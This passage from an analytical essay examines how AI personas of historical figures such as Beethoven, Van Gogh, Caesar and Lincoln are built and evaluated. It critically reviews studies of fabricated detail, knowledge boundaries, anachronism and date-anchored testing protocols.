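Details become harder to trace to their source at two points in this chain. First, GPT-3.5 mixes details from the article with details it made up, and the scripts don't mark which is which. A reader could still compare a script with the paragraph it was based on, but after training, the model's statements can't be checked this way. Repetition can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. If 20 scenes elaborate one sentence about Beethoven's father, the model learns from 20 scenes, but the only evidence for the father's harshness is still whatever supports that one sentence.

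When asked about its parents, the model that Shao and colleagues trained to play Beethoven said that his mother had helped him in his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. But Maria van Beethoven died in Bonn in 1787, five years before her son settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues noted that ChatGPT, playing the same part, gave correct information about the father in almost the same words as Wikipedia. They preferred their own model's answer because its memories and emotions about him seemed closer to how a human would reply. That was reasonable given their goal of believable acting, but it rewards answers for being convincing rather than faithful to the historical record.

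The evaluation was also far from independent. ChatGPT helped write the interview questions, and GPT-3.5, which had invented the scenes, scored the answers. To score factual correctness, GPT-3.5 compared the answers with the same kind of profile that the scenes came from. It could catch an answer that contradicted the profile, but it had little basis for rejecting an invented detail that the profile didn't cover.

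### Van Gogh's letters in the prompt

Putting documents into the prompt lets anyone read what the model received, but whether this preserves provenance depends on what the developers do to the documents first. In *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI*, Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola (2025) built a Vincent van Gogh persona from 863 letters to and from the painter and a 976-page biography published in 2011. A language model acting as a screenwriter turned these into 1,774 first-person "memories". When a user asks a question, a search program typically finds three relevant memories and adds them to the prompt.

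About half of the memories (913) come from the biography, so they are modern authors' interpretations presented as Van Gogh's own words. The biographers relied on the letters, so an event that appears in both doesn't have two independent sources. Rewriting the passages as memories also adds material. In one example, the source passage says that Van Gogh was isolated in Arles in 1888 and that his brother Theo urged him to paint more slowly. In the memory, he asks how he can deny "the fervor that fuels my existence", a question that has no counterpart in the source passage.

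The researchers measured "faithfulness" with a language model that split each answer into claims and checked which ones the retrieved passages supported. The score is the share of claims supported. This resembles the ratio *s*/*n* for fidelity, but the retrieved passages replace the record. With GPT-4, the system scored 0.73, against 0.58 for a simpler version that retrieved raw pieces of the letters and biography. With GPT-3.5, the scores were 0.76 and 0.66.

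A score of 0.73 means that about a quarter of the claims had no support in the passages. Some of those may still be true, since GPT-4's training included a lot about Van Gogh. Conversely, a persona that repeats the line about fervor gets full credit for it. Faithfulness was measured against rewritten memories for one version and against the sources themselves for the other, so the rewritten version could score higher while being further from the record. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola acknowledge that the score doesn't verify whether the retrieved text is accurate.

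They also found 14 memories dated outside Van Gogh's lifetime, and suggest an error rate below 1%. But such errors are the easiest to spot, and this check would miss a memory that put an event of 1882 in 1885. When GPT-4 compared the two versions' answers to 33 questions, each version won 6 times and 21 were ties. The elaborate memories helped weaker models more, winning 15 to 8 with GPT-3.5. A museum that can use a strong model therefore has good reason to retrieve the letters as Van Gogh wrote them.

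### Training on Lu Xun's essays

Further training can also use much better material than a Wikipedia page. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a persona called CharacterBot on 638 essays by Lu Xun, the Chinese writer and social critic who died in 1936. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on the essays and on versions that changed "I" to "Lu Xun". They then trained it on exercises that GPT-4o wrote from the essays: multiple-choice questions, open questions with answers, and plain sentences to rewrite in Lu Xun's style. A language model graded the open answers and the rewriting.

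| Model | Multiple choice | Content of answers (1–5) | Style of answers (1–5) | Style match in rewriting (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 78.7% | 2.83 | 2.82 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 3.21 | 2.54 | 0.471 |
| CharacterBot | 88.0% | 3.21 | 2.89 | 0.937 |

One multiple-choice question asked why Chinese literature had not changed. GPT-4o chose the influence of old-school figures, which is plausible, but CharacterBot chose the lack of a real revolution, the reason Lu Xun gave in the essay. Two human raters with literary training also scored CharacterBot higher than GPT-4o on content, 3.76 to 3.49.

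The tests probably overstate how well the persona would handle a new question. Each essay supplied about three multiple-choice questions, and the researchers randomly assigned 85% of the questions to training. If they assigned each question separately, as their description suggests, a test question had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.15²) of having at least one other question from the same essay in the training set. The model had apparently also trained on the essays themselves. A high score therefore shows that the model absorbed the essays, which is useful, but not that it can extend Lu Xun's thinking to subjects he never discussed.

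### Does further training hide blending?

Thomas prefers putting documents in the prompt to training the model further. In the talk, Thomas argues that further training "suppresses Miranda distortion at the surface while amplifying it underneath", because a small amount of personal writing mixes with everything the model already associates with the name.

The argument from provenance is sound, since a historian can check or replace a letter in the prompt, but not one that a model absorbed in training. In *Lighthouse*, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a chatbot for the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher in South Carolina. On 50 factual questions, a small model trained on the papers beat two similar models without that training, but it gave no sources. A system that retrieved expert-approved answers did best and could cite its sources,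 but the comparison favored it because the researchers had built it from the evaluation's own questions.

But a model with documents in its prompt can still draw on its general training, as the conference's write-up of Thomas's talk acknowledges. Further training is also more accessible than the talk suggests. Shao and colleagues needed about an hour per character on eight high-end chips, which cost tens of dollars to rent for that long. Preparing good documents is the harder part of either method.

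The claim that training amplifies blending has much less support. Thomas draws an analogy with medicine, where some specialised models did worse than general ones because narrow training made them forget what they knew. This analogy supports the opposite claim equally well, because a model that forgets things when trained on Hamilton's letters might forget some of the musical too. CharacterBot's results don't fit a purely superficial change either. After training, its open answers improved by 0.39 points on content and only 0.07 on style, although its style in the rewriting exercise improved greatly. But Wang and colleagues didn't ask questions on which Lu Xun's essays conflict with his later reputation, so their results can't show whether blending went up or down.

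A direct test would compare three versions of one model: one given only Hamilton's name, one given his letters in the prompt, and one trained on those letters. Researchers would ask each version about points where the musical contradicts the record, press it with follow-up questions, and count how often it repeats the musical's errors. If Thomas is right, the trained version should do well at first but worse than the untrained model under follow-up questions. The planned Lincoln experiment can't settle this because it only compares material placed in the prompt: Lincoln's writings, a modern biography, and a bare date.

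## What the person could not have known

Good documents in the prompt don't remove what a model playing Lincoln learned in training about events after his death. The knowledge boundary is the limit of what the person could have known at the chosen date, and it depends on when news could reach him as well as when events happened. When Lincoln wrote to Herndon on 15 February 1848, an American envoy had already signed a peace treaty with Mexico on 2 February, but the treaty didn't reach Washington until 19 February. A model playing Lincoln on the day of the letter should show no knowledge of it.

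### Three ways to get the boundary wrong

Suppose a visitor asks a Roosevelt persona about television. If the persona treats television as part of its world, it has failed to recognise the boundary of what Roosevelt could have known. If it says that it has never heard of television and then explains how one works, it has recognised the boundary but not complied with it. A persona can also claim too much ignorance. A Roosevelt persona set after October 1910 should know about aeroplanes, because Roosevelt flew in a Wright biplane at St Louis that month.

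A persona that refuses every question would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Staying In Character*, which used 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. The character could know the answer at that point in the story for 2,442 of the questions, but not for the other 1,944. They combined the accuracies on the two sets in a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low. When they removed the store of facts from their own system, its personas refused 93.1% of the questions the characters could not have answered, but correctly answered only 10.8% of the rest. The combined score was 17.8%, whereas a plain average would have been 52%. The complete system refused 81.2% of the first group and correctly answered 68.1% of the second, for a combined score of 73.3%. A novel usually shows who was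 present in each scene, but for a historical person, someone would have to work out from letters and newspapers what news had reached that person by a given date.

### Asking the dead about presidents

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had models play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe. They asked each persona who the *n*th US president was, and who was president in a given year, from 30 years before the person's death to 30 years after. They expected a persona to answer questions about its own lifetime and decline those about later years. When not playing a role, the models answered every question correctly.

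They measured three things:

- **Abstention rate:** how often the persona declined or said that it could not know.
- **Answer rate:** how often it named a president.
- **Conditional accuracy:** how often it was right when it did not abstain.

On questions about the years after the person's death, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%. Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano abstained less than 3% of the time. Llama still answered 93.8% of these questions. Its two rates add up to more than 100% because a persona can abstain and answer in the same reply, as Llama did in 60% of its abstentions. When asked about the 46th president, the Marie Curie persona said she didn't know but would ask her husband, Pierre, who died in 1906, and then reported that he had told her it was Joe Biden.

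Abstention rose gradually around the year of death instead of jumping. Bai and colleagues infer that the models have no clear boundary, since even a misplaced one would produce a jump. That holds for a single persona, but a curve averaged over 100 people could also rise gradually if the model had a sharp boundary for each person and misplaced each one by a different number of years.

To look for the cause, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers a model computes internally. When they asked Llama for information about a person, a probe could distinguish the dead from the living almost perfectly. When they instead told Llama "You are" that person, the probe was right about 85% of the time. Other probes, trained to predict whether someone was alive in a particular year, were less accurate the closer that year was to the person's death,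 with or without a role. Llama also gave the correct year of death only 91% of the time without a role and 84% with one.

The researchers conclude that the models represent death unreliably. The evidence about years supports this, but some of the drop in accuracy during role-play may come from good acting, since a model playing Marie Curie faithfully would say that she was alive. When asked "Are you dead or alive?", Llama gave the expected answer 88.9% of the time in role and always out of role.

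Playing a role also made the models worse at questions they should have answered. Conditional accuracy fell by about eight points for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano, and very slightly for Claude. It also fell when the models played six living celebrities, so playing someone dead was not the only cause. A probe that estimated dates from Llama's activations had a typical error of 2.6 years out of role and 10.8 years in role, but it still put events in nearly the right order. On yes-or-no questions about when films, songs and similar works came out, Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6%. Guessing would get about half right if the answers were balanced, so the role may have pushed Llama towards one answer, such as denying that a later work existed.

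The low abstention rates partly reflect the instructions. The prompt gave no date and included an instruction to "only output the answer", which discourages a persona from explaining that it can't know. When the researchers added the year of death and told the model to compare it with the year in the question, abstention after death rose to about 94% for Llama and 98% for Claude, but accuracy fell by a further 6.5 points for Llama and by 13.7 for GPT-4.1-nano. Most of these models could therefore keep to a boundary once they were given one. A death date is also only the outer limit of what a person could have known. TimeChara, which tests the role-play of fictional characters at chosen moments in their stories, sets the boundary within the character's life.

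### CHARM: denying knowledge, then using it

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition and compliance separately, using 40 characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are real and half fictional, and half count as historical. For example, an awareness question asks a historical character, "Do you know what a smartphone is?" The correct answer is no. A compliance question then asks what the character does when the smartphone's battery dies, and the correct choice among five options is "I cannot answer that question." Pairing the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

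| | Chooses "I cannot answer" | Chooses another option |
|---|---|---|
| **Denies knowing** | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| **Claims to know** | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

Other questions concern people and characters from outside the persona's world. A model playing Shakespeare is asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, and then who taught her to play. Han and colleagues call these "cross-universe" questions, but many also involve a difference in time, such as questions to Queen Victoria about Steve Jobs.

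| Model | Recognised the boundary | Respected it | Compliance gap: modern things | Compliance gap: named people and characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

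Recognition failures were much rarer than compliance gaps in most models. For GPT-5.5 they made up 4.5% of cases, against 50.3% for the gap. To check that a model was really drawing on its own knowledge, the researchers also had it play the other character. As Beth Harmon, the model had to say who taught her chess. They then calculated

override rate = *N*(denied, true, confirmed) / *N*(denied, true).

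The score covers only cases in which the model denied knowing the person or character but still chose the true answer. It is the share of those cases in which the model also gave the true answer when playing that person or character. GPT-5.5 scored 510/519 (98.3%), and Gemini scored 388/388.

The formula leaves out the cases where the model chose a wrong answer. GPT-4o denied knowledge and then answered in about 571 cases, but chose the true answer in only 60 of them. Picking at random among the four substantive options would have produced about 143 true answers. GPT-4o therefore seems to have avoided the true answer, perhaps by choosing whatever suited the role, and this is closer to fabrication than to a leak.

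The multiple-choice format probably explains part of GPT-5.5's result too. The prompt told the model to "select the correct answer" and also to choose the answer the character would most likely give. These instructions conflict in the question about Beth Harmon's teacher, where a true answer is on the list, but not in the one about the smartphone battery, since Shakespeare has no true habit to report. In all 643 cases where GPT-5.5 denied knowing the named person or character, it went on to answer the question, yet it rarely made mistakes on questions about modern things. It may have treated the questions about names as a quiz.

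The researchers also asked the awareness and compliance questions in separate conversations, so no visitor would have seen a persona contradict itself. When they asked GPT-4o both in one conversation, it respected the boundary for named people and characters 80.6% of the time, up from 10.4% in separate conversations. Han and colleagues warn that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "no". The reason matters less to a museum, because before each answer its software could prompt the model to state what the person knew, without showing visitors this step.

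The answer key has some weaknesses. The characters labeled historical include Rocky Balboa, whose later films are set when smartphones already existed. Spanish characters had the largest average compliance gap and Korean characters the smallest, but results varied so much between models that this is little evidence about the regions.

### Newer models in free conversation

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested newer models without multiple choice. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The prompt includes the Spanish sentence and lists the languages the character speaks. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different object and place. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang takes the rate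 at which replies name the fact from their own scene and subtracts the rate at which they name the twin's.

Eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) used speech their character couldn't understand at a rate 67 points above this baseline, and speech the character couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above it. In scenes where the model had correctly stated that the character couldn't understand the speech, the rate was still 68 points above the baseline. The compliance gap is therefore not just a product of the multiple-choice format.

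The leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 35.8. All six used the information in at least 99% of the scenes where the character was allowed to know it, so they were not just refusing everything. But some of these results depended on the prompt's layout. Changing it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points on unheard speech and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. A museum that rewrites its persona's prompt should therefore test the persona again.

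These scenes are easier than history in one respect, because the prompt contains the information needed to tell what the character knows, while a model playing Caesar has to work out what Caesar could have known. Zhang also eliminated the leak in the open-weight models by removing the hidden facts from the prompt. Developers can't do this with facts a model learned in training, unless they train a model only on texts from the period.

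### Hindsight that leaves no trace

A persona can also use later knowledge without mentioning it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions were about events that came before the models' training data ended, and others were about later events. If a model gives an event the probability *p*, its penalty is (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Models that followed the instruction should have had equal penalties on both groups, but their penalties were lower for the events their training data probably covered. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups.

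The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had an average penalty of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, had one of 0.204. Yet about 98% of the models' written reasoning referred to nothing after the cutoff. A model playing Lincoln in 1848 could likewise predict civil war with uncanny confidence and still pass every test of abstention.

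Asking the persona what it knows doesn't solve this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told survey personas that they had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. In 96 questions to each of two models, no persona claimed to know any of them. But in a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, personas given the same instruction rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names. The effect is small, and the invented names may just have sounded worse.

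Role-play seems to leave most of the model's knowledge in place. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas, including Darwin in 1882. They then used a probe that separates true statements from false ones, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Scores for discarded beliefs of the period, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light, rose by only 0.05. When a challenger replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the personas defended such beliefs 14.2% of the time.

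### Should Caesar know what a car is?

Shao and colleagues gave an early, strict answer to this question. They wrote that an ancient Roman asked to program in Python "should be confused", and trained their personas on scenes in which someone keeps asking about things outside the persona's world and the persona responds only with confusion. In one of their test cases, a user asks Cleopatra about the car she drove yesterday. One model replies that the word is foreign and asks about it, another talks about a chariot instead, and a third describes a modern car.

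A model playing Caesar is wrong to describe a modern car, and if it describes a chariot, it answers a different question. Caesar could reasonably be bewildered at first, but staying bewildered wouldn't fit the record. In his account of the Gallic War, he describes how the Britons fought from chariots and says he used a water clock to check reports about the length of northern nights. He would probably ask what a car was. He might even recognise the word, since "car" goes back to *carrus*, the Latin word he used for the wagons of the Helvetii.

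Once a visitor explains that a car is a wagon that moves without animals, a Caesar persona can discuss what it has been told, but it still shouldn't mention petrol. Researchers could test this by describing a car to one Caesar persona and an invented machine to an otherwise identical one, then counting the correct details about cars that nobody had supplied.

A role-played Caesar could also reason by analogy. A law traditionally ascribed to Caesar kept most wagons off Rome's streets for the first ten hours of the day, so the character could draw on it when asked about cars. But the comparison comes from the designer, and a listener may mistake it for Caesar's opinion.

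*Mubeen AI* (Aljafari, Alturki and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Saudi company MASARAT that makes users choose between two modes for personas from Arabic history. In Authenticity Mode, the persona knows nothing of the present. A scholar asked about artificial intelligence replies that no knowledge of it has reached him, asks what it is, and offers to consult the principles of Islamic law if it is a new case. In Contemporary Projection Mode, the model applies a thinker's documented method to a modern subject. Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century historian, explains that social media create group solidarity quickly, but that it fades quickly because it lacks ties of blood. Al-Jahiz, a ninth-century essayist who wrote a book about misers, says of people bent over their phones that, had he lived to see this age, he would have written about people who are miserly with their gaze.

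Aljafari and colleagues report no evaluation of either mode. Strict ignorance is easier to check, because any fact from after the person's lifetime counts as an error. Projection can teach a visitor how Ibn Khaldun reasoned, but no document can show that he would have reached this conclusion about social media. The projection label is also attached to the mode, not to each answer, so it may be lost when someone quotes an answer. Al-Jahiz's "had I lived" marks his remark as hypothetical, but Ibn Khaldun's answer has no such marker, and he never asks what social media are.

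The Roosevelt figure in Medora takes a middle course. According to *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026), it searches about 300,000 records and turns modern questions into ones about documented parallels from Roosevelt's time. A question about social media becomes one about reaching the people directly, and the figure is supposed to mention nothing later than 1919. This avoids obvious anachronism and gives the visitor something from the record, but a visitor who doesn't notice the substitution may leave believing that Roosevelt had a view on social media. *The Living Library* describes running the exhibit but reports no controlled test of its answers.

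Bai and colleagues leave open whether a dead person's persona should answer questions about the present. The right rule depends on the use, and a tester has to know which rule the persona follows before marking an answer wrong. For a history lesson or an exhibit, the better default is a persona that knows nothing about the present but is curious about it, because this keeps its claims checkable. Caesar can ask what a car is and respond to the visitor's explanation, while a caption or narrator mentions the law about wagons.

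## Which year of a life the persona speaks from

A persona can mention only events from a person's lifetime and still speak from a point the person never reached. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a paper on steering what language models write, includes sample answers for a Lincoln persona. In one, Lincoln says, "My presidency was marked by personal tragedy," and describes the opposition he met during his "time in office". The events he mentions are real, including the death of his son Willie in 1862. But Lincoln died in office, so he could never have looked back on a finished presidency.

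A persona's opinions are harder to get right than its verb tenses, because people can reverse their opinions. At Charleston, Illinois, in September 1858, Lincoln told a crowd that he had never favoured letting Black men vote. On 11 April 1865, four days before he died, he said he would prefer to give the vote to Black men who were "very intelligent" or had served as soldiers. If a visitor asks about Black suffrage, a Lincoln persona with no assigned year could cite a document for either position, but not for a compromise between them.

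A persona needs a date anchor, the stated moment in a life from which it must speak. The anchor fixes what the persona may know and which of the person's opinions it should express. A cutoff at the person's death doesn't do this. The Roosevelt figure in Medora is supposed to mention nothing after 1919, the year he died, but Novak notes that work on the Panama Canal lasted from 1903 to 1914. Roosevelt was defending an unfinished project in 1906 but could look back on a working canal in 1915.

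### Characters who know the end of the book

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TIMECHARA*, built the first large test of whether a persona keeps to a chosen moment in the character's life. The test has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. A language model extracted scenes from the books and listed who took part in each. The character should know nothing about scenes after the chosen moment. For earlier scenes, the list of participants showed whether the character had been there.

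The prompt included the date and an instruction not to mention anything after it. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o kept to what the character knew when answering a sample of 600 questions.

| Type of question | Example | Date in the prompt | With a dating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future event | First-year Harry: "Who is your wife?" | 46.0% | 94.5% |
| Past event, character absent | Hermione: did you see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak? | 74.0% | 84.0% |
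| Past event, character present | Ron: the same question | 90.0% | 83.0% |
| General knowledge of the past | Second-year Harry: "Who is Dobby?" | 65.5% | 68.5% |

In the dating step, the same model first worked out which book and chapter a question referred to and whether the character had been present. The software then added a warning to the prompt where needed. GPT-4o evidently had most of the chronology but didn't use it unless prompted to check it. The step also produced some false warnings, which probably explains the drop in performance on events the character had witnessed.

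Supplying documents without regard to date lowered accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, got 46.5% of the future questions right with no documents. The score fell to 33.5% when a search program added passages from anywhere in the series, but was 50.0% when the program could add only passages from before the chosen moment. A museum that lets its Lincoln of 1848 search the collected works without a date filter should expect a similar drop.

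Ahn and colleagues used language models as judges and tested them on 300 answers that people had marked by hand. The judges agreed better with the people when the prompt included the correct label, such as a note that first-year Harry must not know about the flying car. Without the label, a judge has to recall the plot. The labels didn't help with a separate rating for personality. There, the judge gave 6.55 out of 7 to the version with the unfiltered search, which revealed the most about the future, and 6.27 to the version with the dating step, so the less faithful persona scored slightly higher. The researchers attribute this to answers like "I don't know what you're talking about", which leave little room for character.

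These labels are possible only because a novel contains every fact about its characters, so if Hermione isn't in the scene, she wasn't there. Archives are incomplete, since Lincoln read newspapers he never mentioned and had conversations that nobody wrote down. Labels for a historical person would need a third value, "unknown", and a judge should penalise a confident yes or no when that label applies.

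### The same question at different ages

A character's values, like their knowledge, can change over time. *ArcANE* tests this by asking a character the same question at several points in a story. In one example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. In the reference answers, Harry refuses early in the series, hesitates in the middle and accepts near the end. The researchers call such a change an arc and divide it into phases. They collected 570 arcs for 87 characters from 19 books and wrote 4,854 test scenarios.

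The main test covered five of the books, with six models and six kinds of background material, such as chapter summaries or retrieved passages. Every model did best when it received a description of the arc up to the relevant chapter. The advantage over the next-best material ranged from 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the test, rose from 57.7 to 62.4. It gained only 0.5 points on scenes taken from the book, 5.2 on new situations in the book's world, and 7.7 on situations in another era. Most museum visitors' questions are of the last two kinds, because no document answers them directly.

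A further experiment suggests that the description can be very short. On two of three models, stating what was changing and which phase the character had reached worked about as well as the full arc, with roughly a fortieth of the text. Another character's arc didn't produce this benefit, so the models were using the content. A curator could write a similar line for Lincoln, such as "February 1848: Whig congressman, holds that only Congress can take the country to war". But the curator would then have already answered the visitor's question, and the persona would be repeating the curator's interpretation.

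*ArcANE*'s scores have a related weakness. The same automated process wrote both the arcs and the reference answers, so a model that receives the arc has a summary of the reasoning behind those answers. Human annotators accepted 205 of 223 arcs for the main test, which shows that the arcs are reasonable readings of the books, but the researchers concede that other readings would be defensible.

Four of the five books are novels, and the fifth is Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. *ArcANE* orders the phases of his life by chapter. Franklin ran away to Philadelphia in 1723, at 17, but began writing the book in 1771, at 65, and shaped his account for his son, to whom he addressed it. A persona of the young Franklin that perfectly matches the early chapters therefore matches how he described his youth at 65. The essays he published at 16 under the name Silence Dogood are better evidence of how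 he thought and wrote as a boy.

### Keeping the periods apart in the files

A developer who wants several dated versions of one person needs source files that don't mix them. Sturgill and Choi (2026) studied such files in *CHRONODOSSIER*, using 311 invented people. For each person, a language model turned a set of facts and a dated timeline into a dossier of 1,000 to 10,000 words. When the model could see all the facts while writing a section, it copied details from outside the section's assigned topics in 29 of 100 cases. When it could see only the relevant facts, it did so in none of 100. A count near zero was to be expected, because the check looked for exact phrases, which a model is unlikely to produce without having seen them. Sections covered their assigned topics about equally well either way.

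Sturgill and Choi then had models answer questions about 32 of these people. With the whole dossier in the prompt, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did about equally well on facts tied to a phase of life and on timeless ones. With only three short excerpts, they did 12.7 and 11.7 points worse on the facts tied to a phase. The two kinds of facts were tested with different questions, so the questions about a phase may have been harder. The search found a passage from the right phase every time, but the excerpts were limited to 550 characters and often cut off the fact needed for the answer. Supplying whole sections fixed 29 of 32 such failures for GPT-5.1 and 25 of 30 for Sonnet.

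This is a good reason to give a Lincoln persona a whole letter instead of a few sentences from it. But Sturgill and Choi did not measure fidelity to real people, and their invented people have a great advantage over Lincoln here because no model learned anything about them in training.

### Thomas and Halpern's four Lincolns

The most developed plan for testing a real person at several dates is the Lincoln protocol of Thomas and the historian Rick Halpern. Like the Miranda hypothesis, it grew out of Halpern's objection, in a memo of February 2026, that "Lincoln in 1858 is not Lincoln in 1863". Thomas's working paper about the memo included an early sketch of the experiment that didn't yet solve this problem. Its example of a primary-source collection ran from the Lincoln–Douglas debates of 1858 to the Second Inaugural Address of 1865, so a persona given all of it would have been a blend of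 Lincoln at different dates.

The version that Thomas presented later in 2026 separates four moments:

- **1847:** a Whig congressman who attacks President Polk's war with Mexico as unconstitutional.
- **1858:** an opponent of slavery who appeals to the Declaration of Independence but rejects Black citizenship.
- **1860:** a defender of the Union who promises to leave slavery alone where it exists and is considering the resettlement of Black Americans abroad.
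- **1862–65:** the president who issues the Emancipation Proclamation and gives the Second Inaugural.

The model plays each of these Lincolns under three conditions. The prompt contains either Lincoln's own writings from that moment, a modern biography, or only the date. Every version answers the same five questions, which cover a president's power to make war, the meaning of free labour, when a higher duty justifies breaking the law, what is fitting for a free people, and what "equal" means. With four moments, three conditions and five questions, there are 60 answers in total.

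Halpern wrote the questions and the marking scheme, which gives no marks for voice. Avoiding anachronism counts for 40% of the mark, consistency with documents for 35%, and contextual plausibility for 25%. The last covers whether the persona shows awareness of what Lincoln knew, cared about and had not yet lived through.

Thomas and Halpern predict that a persona given only the date will produce the most anachronistic answers, and one given Lincoln's writings the least. They also predict that a persona built on the biography might sound more coherent than Lincoln was. In 1858 he often spoke ambiguously to hold a coalition together, and a biographer who knows how events turned out tends to smooth over that ambiguity.

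Thomas had no results to present. He said he had fixed the design in advance in a timestamped preprint, but promised at the end of the talk that the questions, scheme and predictions "will be published". Neither these materials nor any results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Registering the predictions in advance offers little protection against later changes until outsiders can read them.

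### Marking one answer

In the talk, Thomas marked one answer, to the question of when a president may take the country to war without Congress. The model had received only the date 1847. The persona claimed "inherent executive authority" in emergencies and said that the president must act with "energy and dispatch" and that history has vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union. Thomas failed the answer on anachronism and on consistency with the documents, and gave it a low mark for plausibility because it seems to rely on Lincoln's later success in saving the Union.

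Lincoln's letter to Herndon of 15 February 1848, which defends leaving the war power to Congress, shows that the model's answer is wrong for him. But the charge of anachronism is weaker than Thomas suggests. Alexander Hamilton was already praising energy and dispatch in a president in *The Federalist* in 1788, and Lincoln was writing to Herndon because Herndon had been arguing that a president could invade another country if he judged it necessary to repel an attack. The model's answer is fairly close to Herndon's position, so part of its mistake is giving Lincoln the view he was rejecting. Another part may come from Lincoln's later writing. In 1864 he told the Kentucky editor Albert Hodges that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to preserving the nation. A model could mix Lincoln's 1848 and 1864 views from his letters alone, without any influence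 from Hollywood.

Suppose a grader uses the scheme to compare this answer with a plain one that correctly summarises the letter. The marks below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Avoids anachronism (40%) | Fits the documents (35%) | Plausible in context (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and wrong | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Plain and right | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.75 |

The fluent answer's total is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.9. If the grader accepted the points about Hamilton and Herndon and raised the anachronism mark from 2 to 6, the total would rise only to 3.5.

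Leaving voice out is unlikely to change which answer wins here. If the fluent answer got 9 for voice and the plain one 2, voice would have to count for nearly half of the total for the fluent answer to win. The greater risk is that fluent prose makes a grader more generous on the other three marks, and leaving voice out doesn't prevent that.

### Problems with the protocol

According to the conference's write-up of Thomas's talk, the Herndon letter is too late for a persona set in 1847. The mismatch matters because Lincoln took his seat in Congress only on 6 December 1847 and gave his main speech against the war on 12 January 1848. A strict 1847 collection would leave out his best statements about the war. Moving the anchor to 15 February 1848 would easily fix this.

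The last anchor, "1862–65", has a worse problem because it covers more than three years in which Lincoln's views changed a great deal. In August 1862 he urged a delegation of Black leaders to support resettlement abroad, and by April 1865 he publicly supported the vote for some Black men. A question about the meaning of "equal" therefore has no single right answer for this period, and the persona could mix his earlier and later views without losing marks.

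The mark for consistency also depends on what the grader compares the answer with. Thomas describes consistency as whether the reasoning follows "the seeded sources and only these", meaning the documents in the prompt. If a persona given only a date automatically gets zero because it has no such documents, its total can't exceed 6.5 out of 10, and the persona given Lincoln's writings could win the comparison without being any more faithful. If the grader instead compares every answer with Lincoln's writings, the persona that has them in its prompt can copy from them. That fairly tests whether supplying documents helps, but a persona that repeats the Herndon letter from its prompt hasn't shown much. A harder test would supply the January speech but not the letter, and check whether the persona still reaches the letter's argument, though the model may have memorized the letter in training.

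Halpern wrote the questions and the grading scheme, prepared sealed sketches of good answers, and grades the answers himself. He is not supposed to know which condition produced an answer, but he can tell when it quotes an obscure letter. Because he is the only grader, nobody can tell how much of a score reflects the historical record and how much reflects his interpretation of Lincoln. Having a second historian grade the same answers independently would show where the two disagree.

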